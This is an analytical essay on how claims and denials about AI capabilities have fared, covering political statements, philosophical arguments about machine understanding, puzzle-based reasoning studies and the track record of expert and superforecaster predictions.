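Politicians often cite no document, which makes their claims harder to trace. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users found it a smaller advance than they had expected. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that predictions of a rapid take-off to superintelligence had been wrong, because the leading models were clustering around similar scores. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, went further and wrote that the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AI that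 matches people at almost all mental tasks) had in effect been disproved.

Greenblatt's assessment, from the same month, supports part of this. He had thought AI might reach an eight-hour time horizon by then, and it had not. He saw no very large jumps in 2025, but he found that progress was about 50 per cent faster than its historical rate. GPT-5 was good evidence against a sudden leap that summer, but no one could tell from one company's model how far the whole field was from human-level AI, especially as Krishnan did not define "imminent".

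Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made the opposite kind of claim in May 2025. She told a conference on the EU budget that people had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and that "we" now expected it in 2026. A group of scientists later asked her to withdraw the statement, arguing that it relied on predictions by the heads of AI companies, who had a commercial interest in them, and not on scientific evidence.

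The scientists' complaint about her sources was fair whether or not her prediction came true. The year she named is almost over, but nobody can say clearly whether she was right or raised a false alarm, because she never defined "human reasoning". AI has settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades, but it could not design a test that METR's staff wanted to use.

President Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 were about danger more than capability. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* By early November he did not "mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters (November 2026) in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful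 management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg (November 2026) reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...*

The president's tone changed considerably in two months, but he still opposed strict rules. None of these remarks mentions a specific task that AI can or cannot do, so no test result could make them outdated. An official trying to follow his view could not have known which new evidence might change it again.

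### Four ways a claim changes

The same few changes recur in these cases.

| Change | Earlier claim | Later claim |
|---|---|---|
| The date drops out | In December 2024, most experts agreed that AI could not do multi-day projects | In June 2025, "current" models cannot do them |
| One model stands for all | GPT-5 was not a large jump | Imminent human-level AI has been disproved |
| A probability becomes a fact | Existential catastrophe is highly likely not to happen within ten years | Concerns about existential risk are exaggerated |
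| A capability claim becomes a ranking of priorities | Language models lack long-term planning | Existential risk must not distract the government |

Most of the changes happened when someone shortened a longer text, and few came from outright misquotation. Dates, model names and probabilities are easy to cut because the sentence still makes sense without them. The person cutting them may know the background so well that these details seem unnecessary.

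Turning a capability claim into a ranking of priorities requires further judgments. Russell could tell the Lords what language models lacked in 2023, but how much attention the government should give to an unlikely disaster also depends on how bad it would be, how long it would take to prepare, and what else needs the money. Those are proper questions for politicians, but the committee's summary presents its answer as though it followed from the experts' view of the technology.

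## Does a lack of understanding show what a system cannot do?

Stuart Russell told the House of Lords that language models lacked long-term planning, an ability that researchers can test. Many people make the broader objection that AI does not understand anything. For example, the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), an article about a test of expert knowledge, says that people had intelligence before they had language, but that for a language model "language is the intelligence – there's nothing underneath".

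It is a short step from a statement like this to a capability denial:

1. The system does not understand what it is doing.
2. The task requires understanding.
3. Therefore the system cannot do the task.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true and "understanding" means the same thing in each. But people use the word in at least two ways. Some mean an inner grasp of a subject, perhaps a conscious one, like the feeling of a proof suddenly making sense. AI may well lack this kind of understanding, but it is hard to show that any task requires it. Others mean a practical ability to answer follow-up questions, notice mistakes and apply knowledge to new cases. Many tasks do require that ability, but the only way to find out whether a system has it is by testing, and the results settle the question whether or not we call the ability "understanding".

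Chess shows how people can wrongly assume that a task requires understanding. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions. Few people think Deep Blue understood chess as Kasparov did, and it had no general intelligence.

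### Turing's list

Turing (1950) listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including telling right from wrong, learning from experience, using words properly, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He noted that people usually gave no support for these claims. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, each of which had one narrow purpose and was useless for any other. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

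Turing thought many of the limits people had noticed came from the machines' tiny memories. Until shortly before he wrote, machines that could store even a thousand digits were very rare.

Turing also thought that many claims about what machines could never do were really about consciousness. If someone explained how a machine might do one of these things, the doubters would object that the method was only mechanical. By then they were no longer denying that the machine could do it. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, for example, said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. A machine that wrote excellent sonnets without feeling anything would have failed his test.

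Turing was equally careful about what a lack of evidence shows. In 1843 Ada Lovelace had written that the Analytical Engine, a computer Charles Babbage had designed but not built, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing accepted that she had no evidence that it could, but pointed out that, with enough memory and speed, the engine could have imitated any other digital computer, including any that did originate things. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view of machines.

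### Searle's Chinese room

The best-known argument that computers lack understanding concerns a system that performs perfectly. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He compares the symbols' shapes, follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the program is.

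Philosophers still disagree about Searle's Chinese room argument. One common reply is that the man in the room does not understand Chinese, but the whole system, including the rule book, does. Whoever is right, the argument cannot show that a computer would be unable to give perfect answers, because Searle assumed that the room gives them.

Searle's story makes it harder to argue that a system can't do something because it lacks understanding. Anyone who accepts the story must accept that a system could hold a perfect written conversation without understanding it. But the story doesn't show that anyone could build such a system, because Searle simply supposed that someone had written the rules.

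### Bender and Koller's octopus

Bender and Koller's 2020 paper, *Climbing towards NLU*, is more useful here because it predicts specific failures. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and replies in place of one islander.

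The octopus manages small talk well enough. But the other islander then invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how it went. Later she writes that an angry bear is chasing her and asks for advice, saying she has some sticks. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus could not help her because it had never connected these words with things in the world.

They tried a version of the bear question on GPT-2, and the replies were useless. They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they suggested that such sums were beyond any model that had learned only from text.

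That prediction had already failed when Bender and Koller presented the paper in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had published results for GPT-3, a much larger model trained on text. GPT-3 answered every two-digit addition problem in OpenAI's test correctly when the prompt included some worked examples. The prediction covered every model of this type, so it applied to GPT-3.

Today's chatbots can also give sensible advice about the bear, but this is weaker evidence. The internet is full of advice about bears, whereas the octopus had seen only two people's messages. The question itself has been in print since 2020. Many current models also learn from images, so the claim does not cover them.

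Their main argument, that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone, is consistent with these results because they defined meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, such as a speaker's goal. But as Bowman noted, that argument does not predict how well a model will do tasks done entirely in text, such as arithmetic.

### A divided field

In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in language processing, 51 per cent agreed and 49 per cent disagreed that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. The survey statement did not define "non-trivial", so two researchers who expected the same performance from a model could have given opposite answers.

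Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute cited the survey in their 2023 review, *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*. They took neither side, but suggested that language models might have a different kind of understanding from people's. Models would do best on problems that call for huge amounts of recorded knowledge, and people on problems where knowledge is scarce and cause and effect matter.

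One of their examples shows what sceptics have contributed. The language model BERT scored 77 per cent, almost as high as people did, on a test of picking out the unstated assumption behind an argument. Other researchers found that BERT was relying on cues such as the word "not". When they rewrote the questions to make these cues useless, its score fell to about the level of guessing. They could predict this failure because they had worked out how BERT was getting its answers. They could not have worked out which questions to change from a general belief that BERT understood nothing.

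### "True understanding" in policy advice

The idea also appears in advice to governments. O'Shaughnessy (2023) wrote *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, seven weeks before Britain's AI safety summit. He argued that predictions of superintelligence depended on doubtful assumptions, above all that more data and computing power would keep producing better AI. He wrote that AI still made up basic facts, gave unreliable answers to simple questions and could not cope with unfamiliar events. He added that many computer scientists thought only fundamental breakthroughs would produce "provably reliable systems that better approximate true understanding", and that research into them might never succeed.

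O'Shaughnessy wrote that nobody could prove or disprove that superintelligence would ever exist, and that AI would almost certainly keep improving. He advised leaders to ask whether worries about superintelligence were taking resources from work on existing problems, such as disinformation and inequality. He also advised them to ask whether these worries were being used to justify costly policies, such as requiring a licence to train advanced AI, and whether they were moving decisions into security forums that exclude civil society.

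These are good questions whether or not AI understands anything. A licence would cost a small company the same either way. The passage about understanding is weak because it treats reliability and capability as if they went together, when a system can be far from provably reliable and still do difficult or dangerous things.

One of O'Shaughnessy's supporting examples is now out of date. In 2023 he wrote that scientists deserved the credit for discoveries supposedly made by AI, because they had recast old problems in a form that AI could handle. In October 2026, OpenAI's unreleased model made progress on hundreds of mathematical problems, mostly from a single prompt each. O'Shaughnessy had accepted that evidence for superintelligence might emerge one day but did not say what it would look like.

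### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Apple researchers published an experiment that many people took as proof that AI cannot reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, on four puzzles. The researchers could make each puzzle larger without changing its rules, and a program checked every move.

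In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

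Every model's accuracy fell to almost zero once a puzzle passed a certain size. Near that point, the models began to write shorter reasoning, although they had room for more. They did no better when the researchers gave them a method they only had to follow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities, but acknowledged that their puzzles covered only a narrow part of reasoning.

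Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, found that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the models had scored zero for failing to do something impossible. Lawsen also objected that the larger towers required so many moves that models might run out of space or cut the list short. When Lawsen asked for a program that would solve a 15-disk tower, several models nearly always wrote a correct one. But Lawsen ran only a few trials, and conceded that most models had collapsed before nine disks, although they had space for 12 or 13.

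Apple's researchers then removed the impossible crossings and the towers with more than 12 disks. They also showed that lack of space could not explain the main result, because models typically made their first mistake on the eight-disk tower after about 40 of the 255 moves. But they did not accept the programs as evidence of reasoning. Citing Searle's Chinese room, they argued that a system can use tools effectively without real comprehension.

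That position is reasonable for a study of how models reason unaided, but it is much less relevant to an official, who needs to know whether the puzzle gets solved. Shojaee and colleagues also asked how anyone could expect a model to write complex code if it could not reliably carry out a sequence of steps. Lawsen's result does not answer their question, because the Tower of Hanoi program is short and well known. But by November 2026, according to METR, models could finish programming tasks that take a person about a week.

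*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025), a replication, supported each side in part. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river crossings, and it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. It also had little trouble when the boat held two, the size Apple had used for three pairs, but it struggled with four or five pairs when the boat held three. On the Tower of Hanoi, it still began to fail at around eight disks, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time.

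### How small errors produce a collapse

Small, steady errors can produce a sudden collapse, so a collapse doesn't by itself show that a model never understood the puzzle. If a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error is 0.99 raised to the number of moves. The last column shows the result if the model answers each step repeatedly until one answer is four votes ahead, assuming that it only ever gives the right answer or one particular wrong one.

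| Disks | Moves | Chance of no errors | Chance with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | Over 99.99% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | Over 99.99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | Over 99.99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | Over 99.99% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | Practically zero | 99% |

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this kind of voting on a 20-disk tower. They made a separate request to a model for each move and threw out replies with signs of error, such as the wrong format. The system made more than a million moves without a mistake, and small models without special reasoning training were good enough. People had decided how to divide up the task, so the result is weak evidence about whether the models can plan. Meyerson and colleagues left it to philosophers to decide whether such models really think.

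Real errors are not independent, and Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the simple calculation fitted their data poorly. They proposed instead that small inaccuracies build up as a model works through a long task, until they are large enough to produce a wrong answer. Their formula has only two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of plausible ways to go wrong. If there are two ways to go wrong, the formula reduces to

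accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)),

where *c* is the length of the task. With a noise rate of 0.0001, accuracy is 98 per cent at length 50, 63 per cent at length 100 and 22 per cent at length 200. The model works in the same way at all three lengths.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight kinds of repetitive task, using three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most results well but failed completely on one task. They presented the formula as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. The formula does not obviously explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed an 11-move crossing, so Apple's short puzzles remain better evidence than its tall Tower of Hanoi puzzles of a real weakness in that model.

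Newer models also show sharp drops in accuracy. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Accuracy often fell by more than half beyond a certain level of difficulty. The researchers expected a system that really reasons to get worse gradually and one that matches patterns to collapse suddenly. But they pointed out that small errors at each step multiply into a sharp collapse, so a sudden collapse alone doesn't show which kind of system it is.

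### When doubts about understanding predict failures

Sceptics who doubt that models understand have a good case that understanding matters in practice. A person who can count the mugs in one picture can nearly always count them in a similar one, because they know what counting is. We should expect a model without this understanding to answer one easy question correctly and then get a close variant wrong.

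*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, tests for this kind of inconsistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, written in groups of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When models had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, those five averaged 86 per cent and one weaker model scored 19 per cent.

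The questions were not a fair sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and they chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. Some drop was also inevitable, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time will get four independent questions all right only 89 per cent of the time. Occasional errors could therefore account for much of the fall to 86 per cent.

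Questions about visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also revealed consistent weaknesses.

This pattern fits the view that AI lacks something people gain from living in a body and seeing the world. It fits less well with the University of Sydney article's broader claim that there is nothing beneath a model's language, because that claim doesn't explain why the same models do so much better with words than with pictures. The pattern would be stronger evidence if someone had predicted it before seeing the results.

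### What an official can conclude

How much inconsistency matters depends on who is using the system. A hospital that uses AI to read scans needs it to be right every time, so the relevant figure is 86 per cent. A hacker who can see whether an attack has worked needs only one success. On the same exam, the five best models reached 100 per cent when one correct answer in four tries was enough. Doubts about a model's understanding could therefore be a good reason for the hospital to wait, but they give a government no reason to delay its defences against the hacker.

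Impressive performance also does not show that a system has human-like understanding, or that it can do everything a person can. A person who can solve research problems in mathematics can certainly count mugs, but an AI system's success at the first task is poor evidence that it can do the second. An official who assumed otherwise could approve a system that fails at simple work.

When an adviser says that a system does not understand something, an official can ask what it will get wrong as a result. Bender and Koller gave an arithmetic problem as an example, and Apple's researchers gave puzzles, so other people could check their claims. If the adviser replies, as Jefferson did, that even perfect performance would not count, the claim may still matter for deciding how people should treat machines, but it gives no information about what the system can do.

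## How often are such denials right, and do forecasters err in one direction?

A list of failed capability denials cannot show how often denials fail. Seven failures might come from ten denials or from a thousand, and people who compile such lists rarely record the denials that proved correct.

It is just as easy to list predictions that overrated AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a page on an unsigned website, tracks 11 of the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026 the site had settled five of them, and only the prediction that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Someone who read only this list would think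 that people nearly always overrate AI.

Any tally taken before the forecasts' deadlines also makes sceptics look less accurate than they will once the deadlines pass. If forecasters disagree about whether AI will do something before 2030, the sceptics can be proved wrong as soon as AI does it, but they can't be proved right until 2030.

People's memories are also a poor guide to how often such denials were right. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Scott Aaronson recalls that 20 years ago even his most sceptical colleagues named events that would make them worry, such as AI agents breaking out of containment or solving the most famous problems in mathematics. He complains that when such things happen, people now say nobody ever denied they would.

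### The forecasting tournament

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by writing the questions first, collecting probabilities and scoring every question when it falls due. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gathered forecasts from 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests but usually no special knowledge of the subject.

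By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. For four of them, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
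| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' at about 1 in 500. If the results were bound to occur together, that chance could have been as high as the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3 per cent for superforecasters and 8.6 per cent for experts. The table is therefore good evidence that both groups underestimated language models after 2022.

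Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. A general distrust of new technology therefore can't explain the forecasts about AI.

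Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, though there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend. The Institute explained that many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that kept changing slowly. The result therefore does not show that extending a trend would have predicted the Olympiad gold.

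These scores don't help officials decide whom to believe about the long-term dangers of AI. The Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent, so at least one strong denial in the tournament is still unresolved.

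### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, the first of several surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay or folding laundry. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their median predictions with AI's actual progress as of June 2023. The researchers had correctly predicted 2023 for the history essay. AI had reached six milestones earlier than they predicted and had missed the predicted date for six others, so their errors showed no consistent bias.

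In summer 2022 AI Impacts put the same questions to a new group, whose forecasts were much less accurate. Alexander counted nine milestones that AI reached earlier than this group predicted and none that it reached on time or late.

The count of nine early milestones and no late ones is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because no milestone could yet have been late. The earliest date the 2022 group gave for any of them was 2024, and Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023. The size of the errors is better evidence. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of happening so soon. If their probabilities had been accurate, only about three of the 32 milestones would have arrived that early.

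Some of the eight milestones had already been reached when the survey went out. For example, a poker program beat champions in 2019, but the researchers expected this to happen in 2027. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do. But ChatGPT reached five more milestones three months after the survey closed, and the researchers had predicted that those would take between four and ten years.

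Alexander suggested that many experts choose a number of years that sounds right for a problem of that difficulty rather than calculating a date, and that they give roughly the same number whenever someone asks. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, about halfway between staying the same and staying the same number of years away. Forecasters with this habit will seem well informed while AI advances at the expected pace, but their predicted dates will all be too late once it speeds up.

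AI researchers' forecasts also depended heavily on the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and reported a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. That was 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's forecast. When the researchers were asked when every occupation could be fully automated, which means almost the same thing, the answer was 2116, 69 years later.

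*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like this may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Sandkühler and colleagues compared response rates across groups and found that most were similar. In any case, too many optimists would have made the forecast dates too early, whereas most errors about what AI can do since 2022 have been underestimates.

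The largest underestimate seems to have been about mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median answer was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids (Kahn 2026, *Fortune*).

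### The expert panel

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. Its first paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), found that the experts expected slower progress than AI company leaders had been claiming.

The panel seems to have been much closer than the AI Impacts survey on the Millennium problems, but still too cautious. In August and September 2025, its experts gave AI a 10 per cent chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, and a 60 per cent chance by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The panellists also gave written reasons, which show what the doubters relied on.

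Many forecasters pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 25 years. That rate is a sensible starting point, but it measures how fast people solve such problems without this kind of AI. Bryan Caplan had made a similar mistake when he used the history of overhyped inventions to bet against GPT-4. Others argued that language models could apply known techniques but not produce the deep new ideas required. One expert quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution 15 months later.

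The Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution appears before it awards a prize. Several panellists gave low numbers because they concluded that this made the early dates almost impossible, whatever AI could do. The 10 per cent therefore partly reflects how they read the rules.

Another of the panel's results had a more serious problem. The panellists had predicted what share of the panel would later say that a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 had come true, but the Institute reported the result, 23 per cent, as the chance of rapid progress. Someone sure that progress would be moderate might still have expected 23 per cent of their colleagues to call it rapid. After readers objected, the Institute corrected *Introducing LEAP*, its post announcing the results.

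The panel's forecasts have since moved towards faster progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that year. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and, if so, expected it in 2050. Treating 2050 as the median year, this implies a chance of roughly 40 per cent by then. Superforecasters, who were more cautious than the experts in the 2022 tournament, now gave a slightly earlier year, 2047.

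One of the panel's short-term forecasts was almost reached while the survey was still open. It concerned a stricter version of METR's time horizon, which requires a model to succeed 80 per cent of the time. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

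### Predictions of success that failed

In the first few decades of AI research, the best-known forecasting errors were predictions that machines would gain abilities sooner than they did. In a 1960 paper, reprinted in a 1965 book, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He had predicted in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40.

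Muehlhauser (2016) traced many such forecasts to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research on AI risk, to find out whether past hype justified discounting new predictions. He found that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. Simon, for example, went on to say that people would keep an economic advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face. This softens his forecast about employment, but he was still wrong to expect that machines would be technically capable of all the work.

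The most extreme quotation from the period may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found other clear errors in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

Most researchers did not share the optimism of a few famous colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected human-level AI within 20 years and 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50. Human-level AI had not arrived by 1992, so the first group was wrong, and the second was right if one accepts that no system had reached that level by 2022.

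One denial that held came in 1966, when an American advisory committee reported that machines could not yet translate general scientific text and that no such translation was "in immediate prospect". The committee described what existed and limited its forecast to the near future. By the early 1970s, most AI researchers had recognized how hard their problems were.

False alarms continued as the technology improved. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss. His advice depended on two forecasts, that AI would read scans better than radiologists and that hospitals would then need fewer radiologists. The second does not follow from the first, because radiologists also carry out procedures and advise other doctors, and hospitals have to decide whether to trust a machine.

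Car companies promised dates as well. Ford said in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel in commercial service by 2021, and Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Neither happened on time. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) noted that early forecasts had expected mass adoption in the 2020s, and predicted more gradual adoption because of technical, practical and regulatory obstacles. The expert panel thinks growth could still be fast. It expected driverless cars' share of ride-hailing trips to rise from 0.27 per cent to 20 per cent by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

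In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published, which is useful to mathematicians but is not the ability Weil had claimed. Weil deleted his post. Seven months later, another OpenAI model did settle a famous Erdős problem. The critics had been right about GPT-5, but anyone who concluded from the episode that AI would not soon do original mathematics was wrong.

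### Does the error depend on the task?

A survey from the start of 2025, in which 421 people forecast that year's AI progress, offers the clearest comparison between types of question. Most had heard of the survey through a newsletter or social media, and half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030, so they were unusually confident in AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

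| Question about the end of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
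| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were fairly accurate, and the worst of them was too low. Epoch AI thought some people had underestimated the hacking scores because they reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the trend. Others had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might alarm people. The forecasters also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did.

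The forecasters erred in both directions on AI's effects on society, underestimating revenue and overestimating public concern. Epoch AI suggested that people had less good data on these effects than on benchmarks, and so had less of a trend to extrapolate.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts and sits on the Institute's expert panel, found a similar pattern over a longer period. He had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel gave. AI reached 40 per cent a year early and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. But most forecasters, including Todd, had said AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment, and they were right.

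Todd concluded that it was mainly the leaders of AI companies who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. By his rule, someone who allowed six to 18 months for whatever they promised in six would have done well. This is hard to reconcile with AI Forecast Ledger, where three of the four misses are predictions by Musk, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The scoring may explain the difference, because the website counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd's rule treats it as nearly right. Todd also graded forecasts he had chosen himself, including his own.

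He attributed his mistakes about benchmarks to the curve that scores tend to follow. It starts slowly, so a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. An official who sees a score of 4 per cent may feel safe in saying that AI cannot do the task, even though its success rate has just doubled.

For physical work, by contrast, forecasters have tended to expect progress too early. The researchers in the 2016 survey expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, and it still could not in mid-2023. Self-driving cars arrived later than their makers promised. A machine that handles objects or drives in traffic needs equipment, has to work among people and can injure someone when it fails, whereas a language model can easily attempt a mathematics problem a thousand times, and a computer can often check the answer.

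People who call AI a "normal technology" expect it to improve quickly but spread slowly, which fits only some of the results. Customers were buying AI faster than even enthusiasts had predicted, and the share of work tasks done with AI reached 5.7 per cent by the end of 2025, when most of the panel had expected 4 per cent. Wages, output and cars fit the expectation better, so a denial about what AI will do to the economy deserves more trust than a denial about a benchmark, but only for the next few years, because these forecasts cover a short period.

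### A denial about forecasting

AI now competes with people at forecasting itself, which gives a rare chance to follow one denial through repeated tests. In August 2025 Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he thought this had probably been true at the time but that AI was now close.

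Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs regular contests between a team of its best human forecasters and a team of AI systems. The people won by about 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that they won by 0.26 points in summer 2026, a gap that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). On the individual ranking, however, four of the ten people finished above every AI system.

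De Neufville's original claim still holds for the models of 2025. Made today, the same claim is wrong if "compete" means coming close to the very best people, but still right if it means beating them.

### Is a proof of P ≠ NP near?

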